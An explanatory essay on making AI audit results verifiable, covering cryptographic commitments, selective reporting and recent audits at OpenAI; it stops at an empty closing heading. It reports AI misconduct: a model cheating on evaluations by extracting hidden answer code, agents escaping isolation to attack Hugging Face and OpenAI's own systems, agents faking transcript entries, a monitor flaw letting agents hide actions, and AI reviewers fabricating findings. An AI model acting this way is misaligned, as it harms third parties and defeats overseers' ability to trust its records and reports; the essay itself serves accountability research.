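# Verifiable audits of AI systems: how reported results can be checked as accurate

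## What an AI audit is and what its readers have to take on trust

An audit of an AI system is a systematic examination of the system, or of the organisation behind it, against criteria set in advance. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare AI audits with car testing in the United States, where public agencies test vehicles against safety and emissions rules and check the fuel economy figures that manufacturers publish. An AI audit can similarly show whether a system complies with a law or meets an industry standard, or whether a claim by its maker is true. An audit is verifiable when outsiders can check that its reported results are accurate without relying on anyone's word.

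An audit involves three roles. The developer is the company or state body that holds the AI model. The auditor carries out the audit and may work inside or outside the developer. The relying party is anyone who must decide whether to believe the report, such as a user, a regulator or another state. Cen and Alur divide auditors into internal auditors, external auditors whom the organisation hires, and third parties whom it does not hire, including regulators and journalists.

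Outside auditors exist because developers have information that they cannot or will not publish. The auditor sees the restricted material and then vouches for the developer's claims, as already happens in several other industries. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) recommend this arrangement for AI too, but add that it can increase trust only if people trust the auditors. An audit therefore gives some help to a relying party who doubts the developer, but they must also decide whether to trust the auditor.

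In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "audit" broadly to cover an organisation's activities, records and technologies, and they want auditors to examine governance and information security as well as models. The technical checks that researchers have proposed mostly concern a smaller part of this work, in which an auditor tests a model and somebody publishes the score.

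### From model to report

Such an audit has five parts: a model, a test, a harness, a score and a report.

The model consists of code and weights, which together determine how it behaves. The weights are numbers learned in training. Inference is running the trained model on an input to get an output. A language model usually generates text with some randomness, so it can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next.

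The test is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The harness is the software that runs the model through the test. It includes the prompts, any tools (such as database search) and memory available to the model, the number of attempts it gets and the scoring. In a typical run, the harness puts a question into a prompt, runs the model and collects the answer. The answer then goes to a grader, which can be a fixed answer key, a human expert or a second AI model. The harness adds up the marks, and the auditor or the developer writes the report.

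Each of these choices can change the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, cites research in which a single change of technique, such as training a model to use tools or prompting it to reason step by step, raised its results enough to rival those of significantly larger models. A score therefore describes a model in a particular harness, and a reader who knows only the model's name and the percentage knows rather little. The standard calls for details including the exact model version, the number and format of the questions, the grading method, the harness details and the number of runs.

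Published reports tend to fall short of this. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, but all three failed to meet the same seven of the 23 criteria in the comparison. None printed an example question or described in full how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities.

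Better reporting would help readers interpret a score, but not check whether it is accurate. McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard grades only the quality of the reporting, and a developer could complete every item on the list with false information.

### Why readers cannot simply repeat the test

In much of science, a reader who doubts a result can repeat the experiment. Several obstacles make this harder with AI models, and they tend to occur together.

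First, the weights are usually secret. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that developers often restrict access to models for intellectual property and security reasons, and that this makes audit results harder to verify. Weights are the product a developer sells, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The questions are often secret as well. If they appear online, they may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well from memory. Questions about weapons could also teach something to the people who read them. Reed and colleagues describe a private test in the Claude Opus 4 report that has 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps of weaponisation. They point out that without a sample question, readers cannot tell whether the test requires recalling facts or reasoning and planning. They suggest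 publishing one example, redacted if necessary.

Repeating a test to check its result can also be expensive. Running a large model through a long test takes specialised hardware, and more of it if the harness allows many attempts. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, describe repeating a test through a developer's public interface as costly or impossible, which leaves users to trust the reported results. Some models have no public interface. South and colleagues mention software that screens job applicants and models that police forces use internally, and Brundage and colleagues expect that developers may keep certain dangerous systems for internal use.

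Even a public interface may be of little use for checking an audit's results, because the public version can include safeguards that the auditor switched off, and the reader may not have the auditor's test harness. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a highly detailed report may not let others replicate every result, because the model version, the surrounding software or the test may be private.

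### Model A and five ways its report can be wrong

Suppose a developer is about to release a language model, Model A. The developer reports that Model A correctly answers 60 of the 500 short-answer questions (12%) on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, and cites the low score as evidence that the model would be of little help to someone who wanted to make a chemical weapon. On this test, unlike most, the developer wants a low score.

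**The auditor tested a different model.** Developers make many versions of a model before release, and a dishonest developer could hand over a weaker version under the name Model A. A tester could also make the mistake by accident, by loading the wrong file or by testing an early version and never repeating the test on the final one. McCaslin and colleagues warn that early versions can have substantially different, often weaker, capabilities, and that testing teams work under intense time pressure. The effect on the score is hard to predict. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI report in which the version with safeguards did better on two tests than the version without them.

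**Somebody changed the questions.** Suppose Model A would have answered 150 of the original 500 questions correctly, a score of 30%. If the developer replaces 90 of those 150 with questions the model cannot answer, the score falls to 12%. Changing the format can matter as much as changing the content. Reed and colleagues give the example of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, where the model must find all the correct answers. There, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had not shown. There is no need to suspect bad faith, since SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report had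 come out. Testers also shorten tests to save money, or use an early draft of the question set.

**The count is wrong, or the answers are invented.** South and colleagues note that a dishonest provider can make up the model's outputs, or the total, without running the model at all. Honest miscounts are probably more common, and they can be large. Answer keys contain mistakes, human graders disagree, and a strict marking rule may reject a correct answer given in a different unit of measurement. If the grader wrongly rejected 40 of Model A's answers for that reason, the true score would be 100 out of 500, or 20%. Errors can also inflate a score. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that AI graders recognise models from their own family and mark them more generously.

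**The developer reported only the most convenient run.** Because inference involves chance, repeated runs give different scores. Suppose Model A has an independent 15% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly. It will average 75 correct answers per run, with a standard deviation of about 8, and the lowest of twenty runs will average about 60. The developer can then publish "60 of 500" without stating anything false. If it also varies the prompts or the model version between runs, it can choose from a wider spread of scores.

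Something similar happened on a public leaderboard, though there the highest score was the convenient one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. They found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result, and they counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they acknowledge this in the paper.

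Selective reporting can also happen without any intent to mislead. For example, a team may find a bug in its test harness, discard the earlier runs as faulty, and keep no record of them. But people are more likely to judge a run faulty when they dislike its score.

**The developer replaced the model afterwards.** Even if the audit was accurate, users may be getting a different model. Serving users a model other than the one named or audited is called model substitution. South and colleagues compare one form of it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In that form, a company tunes a model for safety, which somewhat reduces its performance, reports the safety results, and then serves the version without the tuning. Providers may also substitute models to save money. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that sends only a small share of requests to a cheaper model, which leaves most responses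 unchanged.

This, too, can have ordinary explanations. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) allows that providers may substitute a model unintentionally, and developers often update their products. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. An honest provider may also run the right model somewhat differently from the auditor. *API-TAIL* treats such differences as legitimate, and a check that didn't allow for them would wrongly flag honest providers.

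In all five cases the relying party sees the same figure, 12%, whether the cause was fraud or a mislabelled file. A way to check the result is therefore useful even to people who believe the developer is honest.

The five cases raise different doubts. With the wrong model, altered questions or a bad count, the developer may have reported the result incorrectly. With the convenient run, everything in the report may be correct, but something may be missing. With model substitution, the original result still stands but no longer describes the model in use. Even if none of the five has occurred, readers may misinterpret the 12%. A model can score badly on a chemistry test because the test is unusually hard or the harness was poor, and still be of real help to a poisoner.

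### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Proposals for checking audit results draw on three standard tools from cryptography.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A public formula turns any file, from a single word to the complete weights of a large model, into a string of fixed length, and in practice two different files never share one. SHA-256, a widely used formula, produces a string of 64 characters. Its hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and capitalizing the first letter changes the whole string, so the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Two people who each hold a copy of Model A's weights can therefore check whether the copies are identical by comparing their hashes.

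A digital signature ties a document to the holder of a secret key. The signer keeps one of two linked keys secret and publishes the other. Software uses the secret key and the document to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document. If the auditor signs the statement "Model A: 60 of 500" and somebody changes the 60 to 50 before it reaches a regulator, the regulator's check fails. But the check still succeeds if the auditor miscounted or lied, because a signature shows only who issued a statement and that nobody has altered it since.

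A commitment is a published value that fixes hidden data, so that nobody can change the data later without others noticing. Suppose the auditor wants to fix Model A's score today and reveal it next month. Publishing the hash of the number 60 would not hide it, since a reader could hash all 501 possible scores and find the match. The auditor instead adds a long random string to the number and publishes the hash of the two together. Next month the auditor reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the score hasn't changed.

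A developer can commit to a model's weights in the same way before an audit begins. If the developer later presents a file as Model A's weights, an auditor with access to the file can check it against the commitment. But the commitment does not show that those weights produced the 60 correct answers.

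## What makes an audit verifiable

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe verifiable audits as audits "for which reported results can be verified as being accurate". The paper gives these audits a single paragraph and does not specify who does the verifying. If only the auditor rechecks the results, a reader who doubts the auditor has little more reason to trust them. For the term to be useful to a regulator or a rival state, that regulator or state must be able to check the results itself, without having to take the developer's or the auditor's word.

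The definition covers only reported results. An audit can meet it even if the test was badly designed, the model deliberately underperformed (sandbagging), or the developer withheld other results.

### Origins of the idea

The idea grew out of earlier work on AI companies' claims about themselves. By 2020 many companies had published ethics principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed that developers instead make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments. They argued that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess. One of their examples is a promise to act in line with society's interests, which is hard to test because it is unclear what evidence would refute it. A promise to follow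 a published protocol for handling data is much easier to test.

Brundage and colleagues call a claim "verifiable" if evidence can show that it is likely or unlikely to be true. This is looser than "formal verification" in computer science, which means proving mathematically that a system has some property. They borrow a framework from safety engineering that separates a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. If the claim is that Model A answered 60 of 500 questions correctly, the evidence might be a log of its answers. The argument consists of the reasons to believe that the log records Model A's answers, and not another model's or something typed in afterwards. A report can include plenty of evidence without such an argument.

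Their 2020 report recommends outside auditors as one way to verify developers' claims. The auditors' reputation and professional incentives are meant to keep them honest, and the report also considers licensing them. Others might still want to check the auditor's own statement. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which Bucknall and colleagues cite, addresses this in a section on "verifiable audits". One aim is to let people attest to an audit's process as well as its outcome, so that developers, auditors and governments have more reason to trust one another. Another is to let users confirm that the model answering them has the properties its developer claims.

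### Assessment and verification

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* separates assessment from verification. Assessment means finding something out about a system, such as what it can do or how it might affect society, while verification means checking whether the system meets a stated requirement or fits a stated description. In the paper's example, trying to discover which data a developer used to train a model is assessment, and trying to confirm or refute that the developer trained it on a particular dataset is verification.

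A verifiable audit involves both assessment and verification. Putting the 500 chemistry questions to Model A is assessment, because nobody knows the score in advance. Checking afterwards that the score was 60 is verification. If Model A would give a poisoner good advice on a subject that none of the questions covered, the assessment has a gap that checking the score won't reveal.

This narrowness can help a developer keep its secrets. Bucknall and colleagues observe that verification mostly strengthens claims that people have already made, and reveals little that is new. In principle, a relying party could confirm the score of 60 without seeing the weights or the questions. But Bucknall and colleagues also note that some mathematical verification methods can uncover properties that the developers did not know about, and that inspectors who visit a data centre to check one thing may learn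 about its hardware and weak points.

### Independent, reproducible, transparent and certified audits

People often praise audits in other terms, but an audit can deserve that praise without being verifiable.

An audit can be independent, meaning that the auditor has no stake in the result, without being verifiable. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, describes its test of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol as an independent external evaluation. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post before publication. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, and that both sides understood it to be about confidential information. But it also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation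 as robust formal oversight. METR's candour makes its figures more believable, but readers still have no way to check them. Conversely, a developer could test its own model and publish a zero-knowledge proof of the score. This is a cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly, and it reveals nothing else about the secret inputs. A sceptic could check that score even though no independent party took part in the test.

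An audit is reproducible if somebody else can repeat it and get the same result, allowing for chance variation. Suppose the developer of Model A gives two laboratories confidential access, and both measure a score of 12%. They have reproduced the result, but a rival state that trusts neither laboratory still cannot check it. If Model A's weights and the questions were public and the rival state had the hardware, it could verify the score by repeating the test itself. However, a repeat shows only how the model scores now, not whether the developer's original run took place as described or was the only one.

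Transparency is how much the auditor discloses, and even a very detailed report can be false. A verifiable audit can disclose very little. For example, if a rule required models to score below 15% on the chemistry test, a zero-knowledge proof could confirm that Model A complied without revealing its score.

Certification adds an authority's judgement that the system meets a standard. A certification body might inspect the developer's offices, interview its staff and sign a certificate. Readers can check the signature, but they have to trust the body about the inspection. Even a fully verified score of 12% cannot be certified if nobody has decided what score is acceptable. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* also uses "certificate" for a record, issued by secure computers, that identifies the exact system an auditor evaluated. Readers can check this record as evidence, but it does not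 express approval of the system.

### Four conditions

A relying party can verify a reported result only if the claim is exact, evidence is bound to that claim, the relying party can perform the check, and the trust assumptions are disclosed.

A claim is exact if two people who had all the facts would agree on whether it is true. "Model A is safe" is not exact, and "Model A scored 12%" is only slightly more exact, for reasons the next examples show.

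Evidence is bound to a claim if it could not apply equally well to something else. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* notes that proving a dataset contains no harmful or copyrighted material does not show that a model is free of such material, because the developer may have trained it on a different dataset. Similarly, unless something connects a log of 500 answers to Model A's weights and to the agreed questions, the log could have come from another model or been made up.

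Whether the relying party can perform the check depends on who they are. A government laboratory may be able to repeat part of a computation that a member of the public could not. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* suggests that ordinary users would need something as simple as a web browser's warning about an insecure site. The paper also warns that current cryptographic methods require so much extra computation that they are hard to apply to larger models.

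Finally, every check rests on some assumption. Comparing hashes works only if nobody can construct two files with the same hash. A check that uses secure hardware requires trust in the company that designed the chip. Bucknall and colleagues note that a state could hide a backdoor in a verification tool it helps to develop, then use the backdoor to feign compliance. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. An auditor can list the assumptions behind its checks so that the relying party can decide which to accept. The same audit may be verifiable for only some readers, since a state may trust a widely studied hash function but not a processor made by its rival.

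### How exact a claim has to be

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day the model launched. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports them as 62.7% and 99.9%. The test consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize used the same set of games for both scores but ran the model in two different harnesses.

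The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

ARC Prize also varied Astra's reasoning effort, testing six of its levels in each harness. The level affects how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

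| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Someone could truthfully quote any of these twelve scores, which range from 17.5% to 99.9%, as "Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3". The two headline figures also come from different effort levels, maximum for the 62.7% and high for the 99.9%.

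There is a reasonable case for each harness. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI complained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. Changing both raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that its settings are closer to how people use its models. It has an obvious interest in higher scores, but the argument is sound for anyone who wants to know what the product can do. ARC Prize answers that a shared, minimal harness allows fair comparison between companies. It now reports both scores, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the two harnesses.

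Accurate scores can mislead when they are reported without the harness that produced them. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, explains that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same mistake. A cryptographic check of the 99.9% and 7.8% scores would not have helped, since both were accurate.

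The Astra scores differ because the runs differed. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got three very different results from one set of runs by changing only how it scored them. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated on the tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task rules out. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

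METR's standard rule is to count attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

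An exact claim about Sol must therefore include both the marking rule and the method for deciding which attempts were cheating, since METR says the result depends on how cheating is detected as well as how it is treated. The detection method is harder to write down, because even under a rule that "cheating counts as failure", a person or another model must judge each suspicious attempt, and two honest judges could disagree. For such tests, an auditor may have to publish each judgement or let the relying party inspect a sample.

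### Fixing the test in advance

Even an exact claim can mislead if its author chose the details after seeing the results. METR could have picked whichever marking rule gave the figure it liked best. But it already had a standard rule, and it published all three figures, which protected its readers.

Companies often settle such details late. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra and found that several scores had changed within hours. The model's reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% in a copy from later that afternoon, and 4.2% again by the time Forlini wrote her article. The score for an older model, Sol, on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI later said that the higher figure reflected a level of reasoning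 that customers could not buy, and that it was looking into restoring the original figure.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes. He said the model version, configuration, harness and grading typically keep changing in the last days before a launch. Some of the changes also favoured OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and none of this clearly points to dishonesty. But readers cannot tell which figures came from the test OpenAI originally meant to run. Chen would like companies to say what changed whenever they revise a score.

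A stronger remedy is to publish commitments before the test begins. For Model A, they would need to cover:

- the weights and code, and settings such as the reasoning effort and the amount of randomness
- the 500 questions and the answer key
- the harness, including every prompt, the tools, the time limit and the number of attempts per question
- the scoring rule, including the exact version of any AI grader, and what happens to cheating, refusals and answers that a crash cuts short
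- the number of runs, and how the auditor will combine them into one score.

The developer and the auditor can publish some of these in full on a website. They publish only a hash of the secret ones, such as the weights and the questions, as with the hidden score in the earlier example. They also need to publish somewhere they cannot quietly alter or backdate an entry.

The developer should commit to the model's weights before it sees the auditor's questions. Otherwise, it could train a version that does badly on exactly those questions. The auditor should commit to the questions before it gets access to the model, because it could otherwise study the model and choose questions that give the result it wants.

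A developer could also manipulate the score through the audit's random choices. Software that makes random choices usually starts from a number called a seed, and under the same conditions the same seed produces the same choices. A developer that knew the questions could try thousands of seeds in private and commit to the one with the most favorable score. To prevent this, each party can commit to a secret number, and both can reveal their numbers once everything else is fixed. The harness then uses the sum as its seed. Neither party can control the sum if the other chose its number at random from a large enough range.

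After the run, the auditor publishes the score, and the relying party compares the report with the commitments. This would show, for example, if the auditor reported one run in the Standard harness after committing to five runs in a different one. But the commitments alone do not prove that the auditor followed the plan. To check that, the relying party needs evidence from the run itself, such as a zero-knowledge proof or a record from secure hardware.

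### Why the number of runs must be fixed

The number of runs can change the score a good deal, but it is easy to forget because it does not change how the test works.

Suppose that 12% is Model A's true rate, and that it has an independent 12% chance of getting each of the 500 questions right. (In the earlier example its true rate was 15%, and the developer needed luck to reach 12%.) The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the result of one run and the long-run average. For a test of this kind it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the chance of a correct answer and n is the number of questions:

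√(0.12 × 0.88 / 500) ≈ 0.0145, or about 1.45 percentage points.

Most single runs will therefore score between about 10.5% and 13.5%. Suppose the developer makes twenty independent runs and reports the lowest. Scores like these roughly follow a bell curve, and the lowest of twenty is, on average, about 1.87 standard errors below the mean. That is 1.87 × 1.45, or about 2.7 percentage points, so the lowest run will average about 9.3%, or 46 to 47 correct answers. The developer has lowered the reported score by more than a fifth without changing the model, the questions or the marking.

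A single run would give 46 or fewer only about 3% of the time. If the developer had committed to one run, a reader who saw 9.3% could mostly trust it. If the developer had committed to averaging twenty runs, the standard error would shrink to about 0.3 points and the reported score would be very close to 12%. Either plan is acceptable, as long as the reader knows that the developer chose it beforehand.

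9.3% is about as low as luck alone can bring the score. Real models consistently get some questions right and others wrong, so their scores vary less from run to run. If Model A always got 50 of the questions right, always got 430 wrong, and had an even chance on the remaining 20, its average would still be 60, but the lowest of twenty runs would average about 56, or 11.2%. A developer who also varied the prompts or the harness between runs could get a much lower score, as the Astra scores suggest.

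The same formula shows why readers need to know how many items a test has. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, pointed out that OpenAI's technical documentation for Astra does not give this number for the hallucination test. A change from 4.2% to 2% could easily be chance on a test of 100 items, but on a test of 5,000 it would almost certainly mean that something about the test or the model had changed.

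### Evidence of selective reporting

The best evidence that selection matters in practice comes from the private testing that Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, allowed some companies. Singh and colleagues found that Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. The site turns votes into ratings with a statistical method that assumes unbiased sampling. Choosing the best of several results violates that assumption and raises the ratings.

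In a simulation, a company that tested ten variants and kept the best raised its top score by about 100 points. On the site's rating scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them. Experiments on the real site showed that submitting even a few private variants brought large gains, and that a company could gain an advantage by submitting identical models.

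The 100 points in the simulation may overstate the distortion. A company that builds ten different models and releases the best one has done nothing wrong, and part of the higher score may reflect a better model. The size of the effect also depends on how much the variants differ and how many votes each one receives. But this defence fails if the models are identical, since any difference in their scores is luck, or if the company releases a version other than the one it tested. Forlini recalls that Meta denied reports in 2025 that it had published results for its Llama 4 model from an internal version, and that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

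*Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026) repeats these findings, including that the site showed voters closed commercial models more often than open ones and removed fewer of the closed models. It also concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. This criticism concerns what the votes mean, and it would apply even if every company had submitted only one model.

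Commitments would remove part of the problem. If a company privately tests twenty identical copies of a model and one scores well by luck, that copy's score will tend to fall back to the average on a new test that the company has committed to in advance. Commitments do not help when the options really differ. A developer that wanted Astra to look weak could try all twelve combinations of harness and effort in private, commit to the Standard harness at low effort, and then accurately report 17.5%. The auditor or a regulator should therefore choose the conditions, or require results for several of them.

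A developer could also publish twenty separate commitments and later reveal only the one that turned out well. A single public registry would make this visible, like the registries where medical researchers record clinical trials before enrolling patients. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* proposes a public registry for records of the systems that auditors have evaluated. The same registry could list every planned test, with a rule that the developer must account for each one. It would still miss tests that a developer ran on its own computers and never disclosed.

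## Independent audits today and how far outsiders can check them

Audits of the most advanced AI models rarely give readers evidence of this kind, so readers have to rely on the auditor. There is a reasonable case that this is good enough. An outside expert with deep access to the developer's internal material and a reputation to lose will normally report what it finds. The reader then only has to judge the auditor, much as an investor accepts an accountant's opinion without counting the stock. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly treats independent evaluations as additional evidence for claims about what models can do and how developers limit the risks.

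The argument assumes that the auditor is free to reach conclusions the developer dislikes, sees the evidence that matters, has time to understand it, and can publish its findings. Several audits at OpenAI in 2025 and 2026 tested these assumptions, and the auditors have been fairly open about the shortcomings of their work.

### Money, access and reputation

Payment is the most familiar threat to an auditor's independence. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. METR avoids this problem. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised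 about $71 million in commitments in six months.

METR still depends on developers for access, since no company has to let it in. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, their report on a serious incident at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) acknowledge that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies and that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They write that these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions.

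Reputation is supposed to counter this pressure, but it only does so if people find out about mistakes. A company with false accounts may eventually run out of money, which reveals that its auditor missed something. But if an auditor miscounts Model A's answers and nobody else can see those answers, the error may never be discovered, and the auditor's reputation won't suffer. Reputation therefore counters the pressure best when other people can check at least part of the auditor's work.

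Limited access can also restrict what an auditor is able to conclude. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for assessing the risks of gpt-oss, a model with publicly released weights. OpenAI fully implemented five of METR's six most urgent recommendations. The sixth was to set clear criteria for classifying a model as high risk, and METR counted it as only partly addressed. OpenAI did not share its risk thresholds, the reasoning behind them or its procedure for setting them in advance. METR could therefore comment on how OpenAI ran its tests, but it could not check whether OpenAI had chosen sensible thresholds or changed them after seeing the results.

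### Three weeks inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, tried a closer arrangement. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the researchers could study internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. It also reports that OpenAI had them accompanied on site and that they worked on company devices that never left the premises.

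The auditors found several new weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. This finding is embarrassing for OpenAI, so the fact that it became public is good evidence for relying on independent auditors. METR had also reported new weaknesses at Anthropic after a similar three-week exercise, which it described in March 2026.

But readers learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers could not independently disclose these redactions. When an auditor cannot disclose redactions, readers cannot tell whether the developer removed a trade secret or a damaging finding. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers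 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers still cannot see the redacted material, but they know whether METR considers it important.

OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes, so readers had only OpenAI's word that the problems were gone. The researchers' summary was also three months out of date when it was published on 22 October, because they had assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

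Some of these restrictions have good reasons. Details of a weakness could help an attacker, and AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Attackers also target auditors. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The pilot's researchers said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

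### The Hugging Face investigation

Even an auditor with good access may be unable to check all the evidence itself. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on many AI agents that it had meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder reports that METR responded by calling for deeper investigations of the most serious incidents, ideally by independent researchers.

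OpenAI invited in Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher on contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited them to examining the period from 26 June to 13 July. Their assignment did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later incident in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat.

The evidence was mainly more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or word fragments) long. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This method could miss agents that had helped in less obvious ways. When the investigators pointed this out, OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196,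 chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

To test whether the transcripts were complete, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. This is a sensible way to look for gaps, but it is not very precise. Even if they had matched all 100 messages, about 3% of the activity could plausibly have been missing. The check also relied on OpenAI for both records.

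The agents had also faked entries in over 7% of the transcripts, although all the fakes the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had made important changes to the message board, but they could not rule it out. In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security.

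The three investigators did not have time to read everything themselves, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were running it. The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with some serious mistakes. One AI reader missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

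Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. The investigators had a second AI reader look at the episode, and it suggested that the first might have been too harsh. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's later comment that the AI readers' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

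These problems affect some findings more than others. The broad findings, such as roughly how many agents used the board, are probably fairly reliable because they depend mostly on searching and counting. The explanation of why the agents acted as they did depends more on the AI readers' judgement.

Outsiders can do little to settle the matter. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over a hundred verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. Even the investigators could not question the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI's own report on the incident drew partly on the investigators' work, so it does not independently confirm their findings. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

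### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

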